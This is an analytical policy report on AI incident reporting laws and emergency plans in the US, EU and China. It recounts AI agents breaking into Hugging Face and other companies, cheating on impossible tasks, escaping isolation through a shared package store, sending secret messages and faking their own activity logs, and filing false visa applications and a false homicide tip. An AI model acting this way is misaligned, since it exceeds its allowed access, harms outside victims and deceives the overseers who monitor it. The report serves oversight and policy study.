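Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 sets the same limit. An Illinois law that passes before June and sets no effective date takes effect the following January, so SB 315 will probably take effect at the same time as New York's law.

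All three states define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), so the shorter deadlines won't make more kinds of incident reportable. If the Hugging Face break-in had qualified, and OpenAI were counted as discovering it on 20 July, when it traced the attack to its own agents, California's deadline would have been 4 August. A 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July, the day the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it.

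### California's decision on the Hugging Face break-in

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the same hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office has given little public explanation. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

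Arnold and Llerena had examined the definition in July and found it far from clear that the law applied. Three of its four categories require physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody had reported either. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, occurs outside a test designed to elicit it, and involves materially increased catastrophic risk.

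They thought the break-in arguably met the second part, because OpenAI had intended to test hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The third part looked hardest to meet because the attack had injured nobody and cost little money.

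The evidence of deception became much stronger after Snow spoke. On 26 August METR reported on the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had sent each other secret messages and faked entries in their own activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring.

The remaining question is catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and about 700 agents had just joined such an attack. However, the attack copied source code and test answers, which is weak evidence of harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic. Snow's conclusion is still defensible, but the case against it is stronger than when he gave it.

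His statement doesn't settle the matter legally. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, decides whether to sue for a penalty, and he has announced an investigation into the hack.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the fourth category is circular. A developer has to report an event only if it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, but officials need the report to find out whether it does. They would require developers to report stolen model weights and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt, as well as events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose security failures. They would allow more time to report less urgent cases. If rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident, they suggest that the developer send a simple notice first and a fuller report once the incident is over or officials ask for one.

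Arnold and Llerena's point about theft and loss of control is hard to dispute. "Unexpected" would need a tighter definition, since new models often surprise the people who train them. The proposal would let an agency refine the list through regulations, which would help.

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no such power. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. To widen the definition of an incident, the legislature would have to act on its own initiative.

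In August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in.

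OpenAI's wording closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't cover Anthropic's visa applications or the false homicide tip, since neither compromised confidential information. The part that Engadget quotes calls for monitoring but doesn't mention reporting. Monitoring would have helped in July, when OpenAI apparently noticed nothing until Hugging Face began tracking the attack. Without a wider duty to report, though, a company could detect a similar attack and not tell California about it.

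*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a first step that relies on companies to manage risks while giving officials ways to check their claims. California still has to decide how to sort the incident information it receives, and the study argues that the state will need to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It currently has few ways to do so, because a report of only a few sentences might meet the law's minimum.

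### Securities, infrastructure and data breach laws

More general laws can still require a report when an AI system is involved. A Reuters explainer of 16 September, carried by CNA, covers two kinds, securities disclosure laws and data breach laws. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) provides for a third reporting scheme.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | First deadline |
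|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Public companies, to investors | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it is material |
| CIRCIA | Many companies in critical infrastructure, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, but only once a final rule is in effect |
| Data breach laws in all 50 states | Organisations that hold personal data, to the people affected and sometimes to regulators | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state |

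The SEC rule is about losses to investors, so an alarming incident can fall outside it. When Google's Gemini model broke into a company during an outside test in May 2026, the damage was almost certainly too small to matter to shareholders of Google's parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that summer. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, according to a photo caption in Hoefer, so the rule may soon apply to it. The four-day deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding.

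CIRCIA could bring in more reports from the victims of AI agents, such as hospitals and power companies, but only after CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. The Reuters explainer does not list CIRCIA among existing duties, which is weak evidence that the rule was still not in force in September. Even after it takes effect, the rule will generally require nothing from the laboratory whose agent broke in.

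State breach laws apply only if personal information is exposed, which did not happen in most of the reported attacks of 2026. Some states require notice only to the people affected, so regulators may not learn of a breach. Federal laws on health and financial data also focus on exposed records.

A company that discovers alarming AI behaviour during a test may therefore have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and investors lost nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act if the company had hidden known dangers or made false claims about its safeguards. Any penalty would come months later, so officials still wouldn't get an early report.

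### The White House Accord

The Accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 does not require them to report incidents to the government. It sets out four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company first monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks those controls, an outside auditor tests them, and an independent board committee receives the results.

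Information about a failure would therefore go to the company's own directors. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The document also doesn't say who will do the audits or set technical standards for them. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

On 3 December officials met the six companies to set dates, as CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have:

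- an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models
- an announced process for introducing controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways.

Each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. These steps could help a company notice an escaped agent sooner. That would have mattered in Philadelphia, where Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip. But none of the steps requires a company to tell a government or a victim what it finds.

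### The October demand

In early October, after Anthropic's visa applications became public, the Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm. The task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders also warned they would not tolerate delayed notification.

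The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October and agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. The report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan, the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

The White House's AI task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, but sources differ on when that period began. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from the adoption of the charter, which would make the recommendations due on 12 February 2027. MeriTalk counts from the announcement on 4 October, which would make them due on 1 February.

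Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the reporting process, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Because it includes jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, this list is wider than the federal guidance's category of control incidents, which excludes actions that an outsider directs. By early December the White House did not appear to have published a deadline for reports or a start date for the system.

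The demand has little legal force of its own. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but generally needs authority from Congress to impose a new duty on private companies. UA.News, relaying Anadolu Agency and Axios, found no mention of how the government would check compliance or penalize companies. About a week later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, which suggests that the earlier statement had not made reporting mandatory.

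The administration could try to require incident reports under an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the act to require developers of the largest models to report on training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on this use of the act. If he used the act to require incident reports, a company might argue that Congress wrote it to secure defence supplies.

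For now, officials are relying on the threat of enforcement under other laws. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said it would coordinate with the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the task force. A company that does not disclose an incident could therefore be investigated over its safety claims, even though withholding the information may be legal.

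Legal experts cited in the same article doubt that product liability and anti-hacking laws will work well, because the people who drafted them did not have AI models in mind. The main federal anti-hacking law generally applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, which is difficult to show if nobody at the company chose the target. Clayton thinks a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. That is a reasonable principle for a new law, but under the current one prosecutors generally have to prove knowledge or intent.

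The demand will probably work best on large developers that want the government's goodwill. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications and assured the task force that the activity had stopped. But a company can disclose an incident only after noticing it. The first visa application was made in May and the rest in August, and the government learned of them only in the autumn.

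### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This was almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers based on what they can do, rather than only on how much computing power went into them.

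Developers of those models would have seven days after discovering dangerous activity to report it to the department. In the gravest cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself without human help, the department would have to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees within 48 hours. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists what developers would report:

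- a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them
- abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own
- other risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

Several of these items apply even if no harm occurs, and some require only evidence of a dangerous ability, not an incident. The bill would therefore require early warnings as well as incident reports. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, assuming the department had designated the models, because the agents got around the limits that OpenAI had set. The visa applications are more doubtful because they look more like a blunder than an attempt to evade oversight.

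Like China's rules, the bill would let companies send a first report and add details later. That makes reporting within seven days realistic even for a confusing incident. The bill does not appear to have advanced since June.

In early June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a rival proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also give NIST's AI centre a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

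Senators have discussed a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Department could demand evidence that companies were taking reasonable precautions. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

The draft from Trahan and Obernolte would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Lawyers call this pre-emption. States could still regulate models after release and apply general laws to AI. Supporters such as Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, fear that fifty different sets of rules would make American companies fall behind China. Critics think states should be free to pass stronger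 safety laws.

The argument that state rules conflict is fairly weak for incident reports. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, and a company that can report within 72 hours can meet the deadlines in all three. To avoid duplicate reports, SB 53 also lets California accept a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. The case for federal involvement is stronger for incident response, because a state disaster agency has less expertise in national security.

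Pre-emption could also remove the state duties where they matter most. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during training and testing, which the draft would bar states from regulating. If Congress also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, federal law might not require companies to report a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, and California could not correct this for three years.

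The executive branch has tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes federal action to penalise states that regulate AI and says it is uncertain whether this will deter them. Illinois, at least, was not deterred. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and SB 53 stops applying only where federal law overrides it. When the Carnegie study appeared in November 2026, California was still working out how to implement SB 53.

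The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so Moran would have to introduce his again. The task force's recommendations are due about a month later, so any that require legislation will go to the next Congress.

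## Getting candid reports and learning from them

A government can require a company to report an AI incident, but how much it learns depends on how willing the company is to explain itself. The Trump administration tried to make companies more willing in two ways. In October 2026 its task force threatened developers that delayed, and in November it advised federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that came forward.

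The argument for going easier has four steps:

1. The developer usually learns of a failure first.
2. A candid report exposes it to lawsuits, regulators and rivals.
3. It will therefore report late, or leave out as much as it can.
4. Governments can change this only by making silence more costly or candour less costly.

The developer isn't always the first to learn of an incident, as the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Tencent cases show. But the developer has the logs of the agent's instructions and reasoning, so officials need its report even if they have already heard from the victim.

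Candid reporting carries risks for developers. California's attorney general announced an investigation after the Hugging Face break-in, and the AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after both had volunteered disclosures. A detailed report may also reveal training methods to rivals. The size of these risks is unclear. No developer appears to have paid a fine over the 2026 incidents by early December, and a company that stays silent risks having a victim or a researcher expose the incident.

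Evidence from other industries suggests that fear of liability makes people report less. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though they may not act as they said. The study also cites research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear litigants will use them. This would be especially damaging in AI, where investigators depend on logs.

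### What delayed the reports of 2026

A report may be late because the company did not notice the event sooner, rather than because of liability, so the table lists the steps separately. All dates are in 2026, and a dash means that no date appears to be public.

| Case | Event | Developer detects it | Victim learns of it | A government learns of it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, on its own | By 23 July (European Commission) | 16 July, by the victim |
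| Medicare breach | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim is a government agency) | By 28 September |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | By 30 July | – | Before publication (European Commission) | 30 July |
| Gemini breach | May | – | – | – | About September |
| Anthropic's visa applications | 1 in May, 19 in August | Late September | By early October | By early October (the victim is the State Department) | Early October |
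| False homicide tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | Early October (the victim is a police force) | Early October |
| OpenAI agents on RubyGems | May | – | – | No formal report to the Commission by mid-September | By mid-September, by researchers |
| Agents on Tencent's cloud | 28 September–8 October | By 16 October | – | – | 14 October, by researchers |

TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* unfairly accuses Anthropic of hiding the false homicide tip for more than two months. The company didn't know about the tip for most of that time. It found the visa applications in late September too, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. In both cases, legal protection could therefore have shortened only about the last two weeks of the delay.

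The Medicare breach fits the argument for protection better, since OpenAI knew about it for weeks before emailing Australia. Even here, fear of liability may not have caused the delay. Jason Kwon later said that it is better to inform with partial information, which suggests that the company had been waiting until it knew more.

Outsiders published fastest. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it three days after the attack ended, and the researchers who found the agents on Tencent's cloud published six days after the last activity. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because outsiders can only find incidents that are visible from outside.

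Fear of liability might also delay detection, because a company that worries about what it will find has a reason not to look. The public record of these cases can't show whether that happened.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices and examine how nine American industries have made them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table below applies their scheme to NASA's confidential aviation reporting system and to California's SB 53.

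| Choice | Options | NASA's aviation scheme | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Aviation staff, to NASA | Developers and the public, to the state's disaster agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety, and some security |
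| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential; NASA then removes names | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | NASA shares lessons with the industry | Officials may share reports within government and must summarise them each year |

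The choice of goal largely determines the other choices. A single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. In the nine industries, regulators generally run the mandatory schemes, while schemes run by other agencies are usually non-punitive. A country that wants both learning and accountability may therefore need two systems.

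Learning also requires reports of events that did no harm, because they are far more common than harmful ones. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But separate reporting systems can multiply until nobody sees all the incidents. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them.

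Wei and Heim studied only US industries with well-established reporting, and did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. They also left out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. Their work is a good guide to building a reporting system, but it doesn't show that such a system would make AI safer.

### Compulsory, voluntary and public reporting

The best evidence for penalizing companies that don't report incidents comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim describe 2023 research by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because firms became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1%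 fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Vague reporting duties encourage the same behaviour. When US road safety officials were unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the defects officials had identified. An AI laboratory could just as easily argue that an agent's escape didn't demonstrate "materially increased" risk.

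Governments can encourage companies to report incidents without relying on fines. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers joining a voluntary reporting scheme pay a deposit, which they get back in stages if they take part in good faith. A company that withheld a report could then lose money even if no law required it to report. However, someone would still have to discover that the company had withheld it, and the companies with the most to hide could decline to join.

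Voluntary schemes can collect the near misses that mandates usually leave out, but they depend on companies taking part. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The details of how they use the agreement are unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Anthropic's models were breaking into companies from April 2026, and there is no public sign that the agreement led Anthropic or anyone else to warn other developers before July.

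Public reporting can mean reports from the public or reports to the public. Reports from the public are valuable when knowledge of the harm is scattered. For example, US agencies learn about pesticides partly from farm workers, doctors and poison control centres. People harmed by a chatbot may be just as scattered.

The main comparison of public reporting between countries is the American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025). The think tank reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or customers. Its online summary doesn't name the companies, give the number from each country or define "detailed". If the sample was split evenly, nine of fifteen American companies did so and none of the fifteen Chinese ones, a gap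 too wide to be explained by chance.

The gap is evidence about openness, but it is weak evidence of what governments know. The review counted voluntary publications, but Chinese companies must also report some incidents to the state, often quickly, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). American Security Project also had an interest in the result, because it campaigns for the United States to win the AI race.

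Publishing threat reports is also a limited test of candour. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly report how criminals misuse their models, but that is much easier than admitting that their own agents have broken into a company. Openness also does not guarantee safe practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

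### Aviation's two systems

US aviation agencies treat minor errors differently from accidents, which lets them learn from mistakes and still hold people accountable. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, but no other aircraft is near. The pilot can report the error to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lesson. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots and airlines, generally can't use the report to punish the pilot.

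If the same mistake causes a collision, the protection doesn't apply. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates with or without the airline's consent. The board can't punish anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, although the people suing can use the underlying facts. The board also lets outside parties join the investigation, and access to the evidence gives them a reason to cooperate.

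NASA runs aviation's voluntary reporting scheme, which has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) credits the NTSB with it instead. Wei and Heim give NASA's independence from the regulator as one reason people in aviation trust the scheme.

US railways copied aviation's scheme, but it largely failed. NASA runs the railway version too, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since they compete fiercely and already guard information about their models and training data. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

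Aviation reports also come from individuals, and a pilot can report a mistake without the airline's approval. A laboratory's lawyers, however, will read its report before any official does. A confidential channel for laboratory staff would therefore resemble the aviation scheme more closely than a liability waiver for their employer would.

The most serious objection to protecting those who report incidents is that it may shield negligence. Suppose a laboratory carelessly leaves a test connected to the internet, its agent deletes a hospital's records, and the laboratory reports this within an hour. If the report brings immunity, the hospital bears the loss, and other laboratories learn that reporting an incident quickly costs them less than securing their tests.

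A narrower rule would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence, but let them and the hospital prove the carelessness from logs and witnesses. The laboratory would still face some risk, because investigators could learn from the report where to look. That seems fair once someone has been harmed. As in aviation, broader protection could be kept for events that harmed no outsider, such as when a monitor stops an agent from leaving its sandbox. China's rules instead reserve leniency for operators that had reasonable protections in place.

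### The advice of November 2026

On 12 November, officials from the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They said the agencies' standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Eastland's account relies on one unnamed official, and the White House does not appear to have published the advice.

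According to the official statement about the meeting, reported in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, participants discussed how critical infrastructure providers could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Those companies are mostly potential victims, whereas Eastland describes help for AI developers. Both accounts may be accurate, but protecting a bank that reports an attack raises much less concern about negligence than protecting the laboratory whose AI agent attacked it.

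Eastland calls the advice a turnaround from the October threats. The change may have been less sudden. MeriTalk reports that the task force's head, Jay Clayton, had already said in October that he wanted dialogue with companies to be candid without holding back their work.

As reported, the advice would give companies only weak protection. It concerns action by federal agencies, so victims and California's attorney general could still sue. A company that discovers an incident in the eleventh month can't be sure that the leniency will outlast the investigation. Unlike NASA, the agencies that receive a report may also be able to punish the company once the leniency ends.

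Eastland also mentions no conditions for leniency. Agencies could reasonably ask for a fast and complete report in return, and exclude cases of recklessness. They could also publish the number of reports they receive, since otherwise nobody will be able to tell after 12 months whether the leniency worked.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies some protection when they share information about digital threats. In September, Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the act would expire at the end of that month, but by November it was due to expire in December, so Congress had evidently extended it briefly. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) points out that the task force did not say in its statement whether any new protection would extend or replace the act.

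### What METR and Redwood could examine

Even a prompt and honest report is only the developer's account. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outsiders check part of its evidence. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

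METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms in unusual detail.

| The investigators could examine | The investigators could not examine |
|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board | A small share of the related activity, which the data did not capture |
| About 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning | Earlier incidents during training |
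| Events from 26 June to 13 July, though they concentrated on the last week | The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| How the agents cooperated and why they joined the attack | How OpenAI investigated the attack and what it planned to fix |

This access revealed two problems that Hugging Face could not have found from its own logs. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents, but they communicated through a shared store of software packages. Any laboratory can check its own tests for both problems.

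The evidence was hard to use. The records were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had also successfully disguised commands, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

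METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be lenient. A commenter on METR's post on the online forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary.

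METR has since called for root cause investigations to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August investigation could not determine either, because earlier training incidents and planned fixes were outside its scope. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

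### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends making such investigations compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Kara wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, making it easier to trace an agent to its developer, and testing legal protection for early and candid reports.

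Covering near misses would close a large gap in laws such as SB 53, but it could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Wei and Heim say that reporting near misses is usually voluntary and that researchers agree it should not lead to punishment. As a compromise, large developers could include near misses in the summaries of internal risk they already send California every three months. They would need to report within days only those in which an agent reached an outsider or evaded its monitors.

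Compulsory investigations would remove the problem of permission that METR faced, but few people outside the laboratories can analyse the records of a thousand agents, and many of those who can depend on laboratories for access or funding. A public investigator would need its own staff, computing power and legal right to the evidence. It would also need a high threshold for opening an investigation, or it would spend months on cases like the visa applications, where the basic facts may be enough.

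GovAI wants developers to share lessons across the industry as well. The main objection is that describing how an agent escaped may help an attacker or another agent repeat the escape. Wei and Heim distinguish security flaws, which are risky to share but which developers can often patch, from safety hazards, which others must know about to learn from them. Developers could publish the general lesson at once, but share a working escape method only privately until others have fixed the flaw it uses. Rivals may also worry that exchanging this information breaks competition law, so a government would need to clarify what the law allows.

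Kara's last recommendation is that developers plan how to fix each failure and that someone check whether they have done so.

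## Emergency plans and powers to stop an AI system

An AI emergency is an AI incident, or an imminent threat of one, that could do serious harm before ordinary procedures can prevent it. China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, similarly defines emergencies in general as sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society and require emergency measures. The EU's AI Act doesn't define an AI emergency, and US federal law doesn't appear to either.

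A government needs three things in an emergency, and people often run them together:

- a plan, which sets out who does what
- a power, which is the legal authority to order someone to stop
- a capability, which is the technical means to carry out the order.

A government may have an emergency plan and the power to order an AI system shut down, but the company running the system is usually the one that can shut it down, and that company may be in another country.

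Stopping an AI system can mean ending one agent's run, pausing a model's training, blocking its release, removing an app from stores or disabling a model for every customer. Ending a run causes little disruption, but disabling a popular model can halt the work of thousands of businesses. Officials therefore need stronger evidence for the more disruptive measures.

### China's general and cybersecurity plans

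The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued China's *National General Emergency Plan* in February 2025, replacing arrangements from 2005. The plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. It classes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents, along with fires and nuclear accidents. The CAC coordinates the response to these security incidents.

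The plan mentions AI safety only once, in a long list of things authorities should monitor, along with the weather, infectious diseases and unusual financial movements. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) overstates this when it says China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. The plan tells authorities to monitor both, but it does not make AI incidents a class of emergency. Officials would have to treat a runaway agent as a cybersecurity, data security or information security incident.

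Two of the plan's general rules would suit AI incidents well. Local authorities must immediately report any event that could become a major emergency, whatever its current grade. They should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. An escaped AI agent may have done little damage when officials first hear of it, so a response based only on damage so far could come too late.

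The general plan leaves the conditions for each response level to more specialised plans. For cybersecurity, the CAC issued a national plan in 2017 with these tiers:

| Incident grade | Warning colour | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Red | Level I: a national command centre directs the response, and the CAC's emergency office works around the clock |
| Major | Orange | Level II: the affected province or ministry leads and keeps the emergency office informed |
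| Relatively large | Yellow | Level III: the affected area or department follows its own plan |
| General | Blue | Level IV: the affected area or department follows its own plan |

A warning can come before any harm, but the response levels are for incidents that have happened or are about to. Some sectors have their own plans. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security, for example, also uses four grades and puts a leadership group inside the ministry in charge. If an AI agent stole a manufacturer's data, officials might have to work out which plan took priority.

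### China's guide for generative AI

The most detailed Chinese document on AI emergencies is a guide from the standards committee TC260 for companies that provide generative AI services and the authorities that deal with them. TC260 published a draft on 18 December 2024 and took comments for less than two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the final version 15 September 2025, and TC260 released it a week later.

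AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, groups the incidents it covers into three types:

- content security, such as illegal or harmful output, including advice on hacking or stealing data
- data security, such as leaks, tampering and poisoned training data
- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service until it fails.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories of incidents. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because China's general standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents also has ten categories, and the guidelines closely follow such standards.

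Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society. The top level, "especially major", covers events such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The second level, "major", includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. The lower two are "significant" and "general".

The response has four steps:

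1. Prepare. The company appoints a response team, decides who can escalate an incident, and runs training and drills.
2. Monitor and warn. It watches the model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic in real time, with automatic alerts.
3. Respond. It classifies the incident, activates its plan, contains the problem and reports to the regulator. Containment can include suspending the service or retraining the model.
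4. Review. It audits what happened and updates its plans and training.

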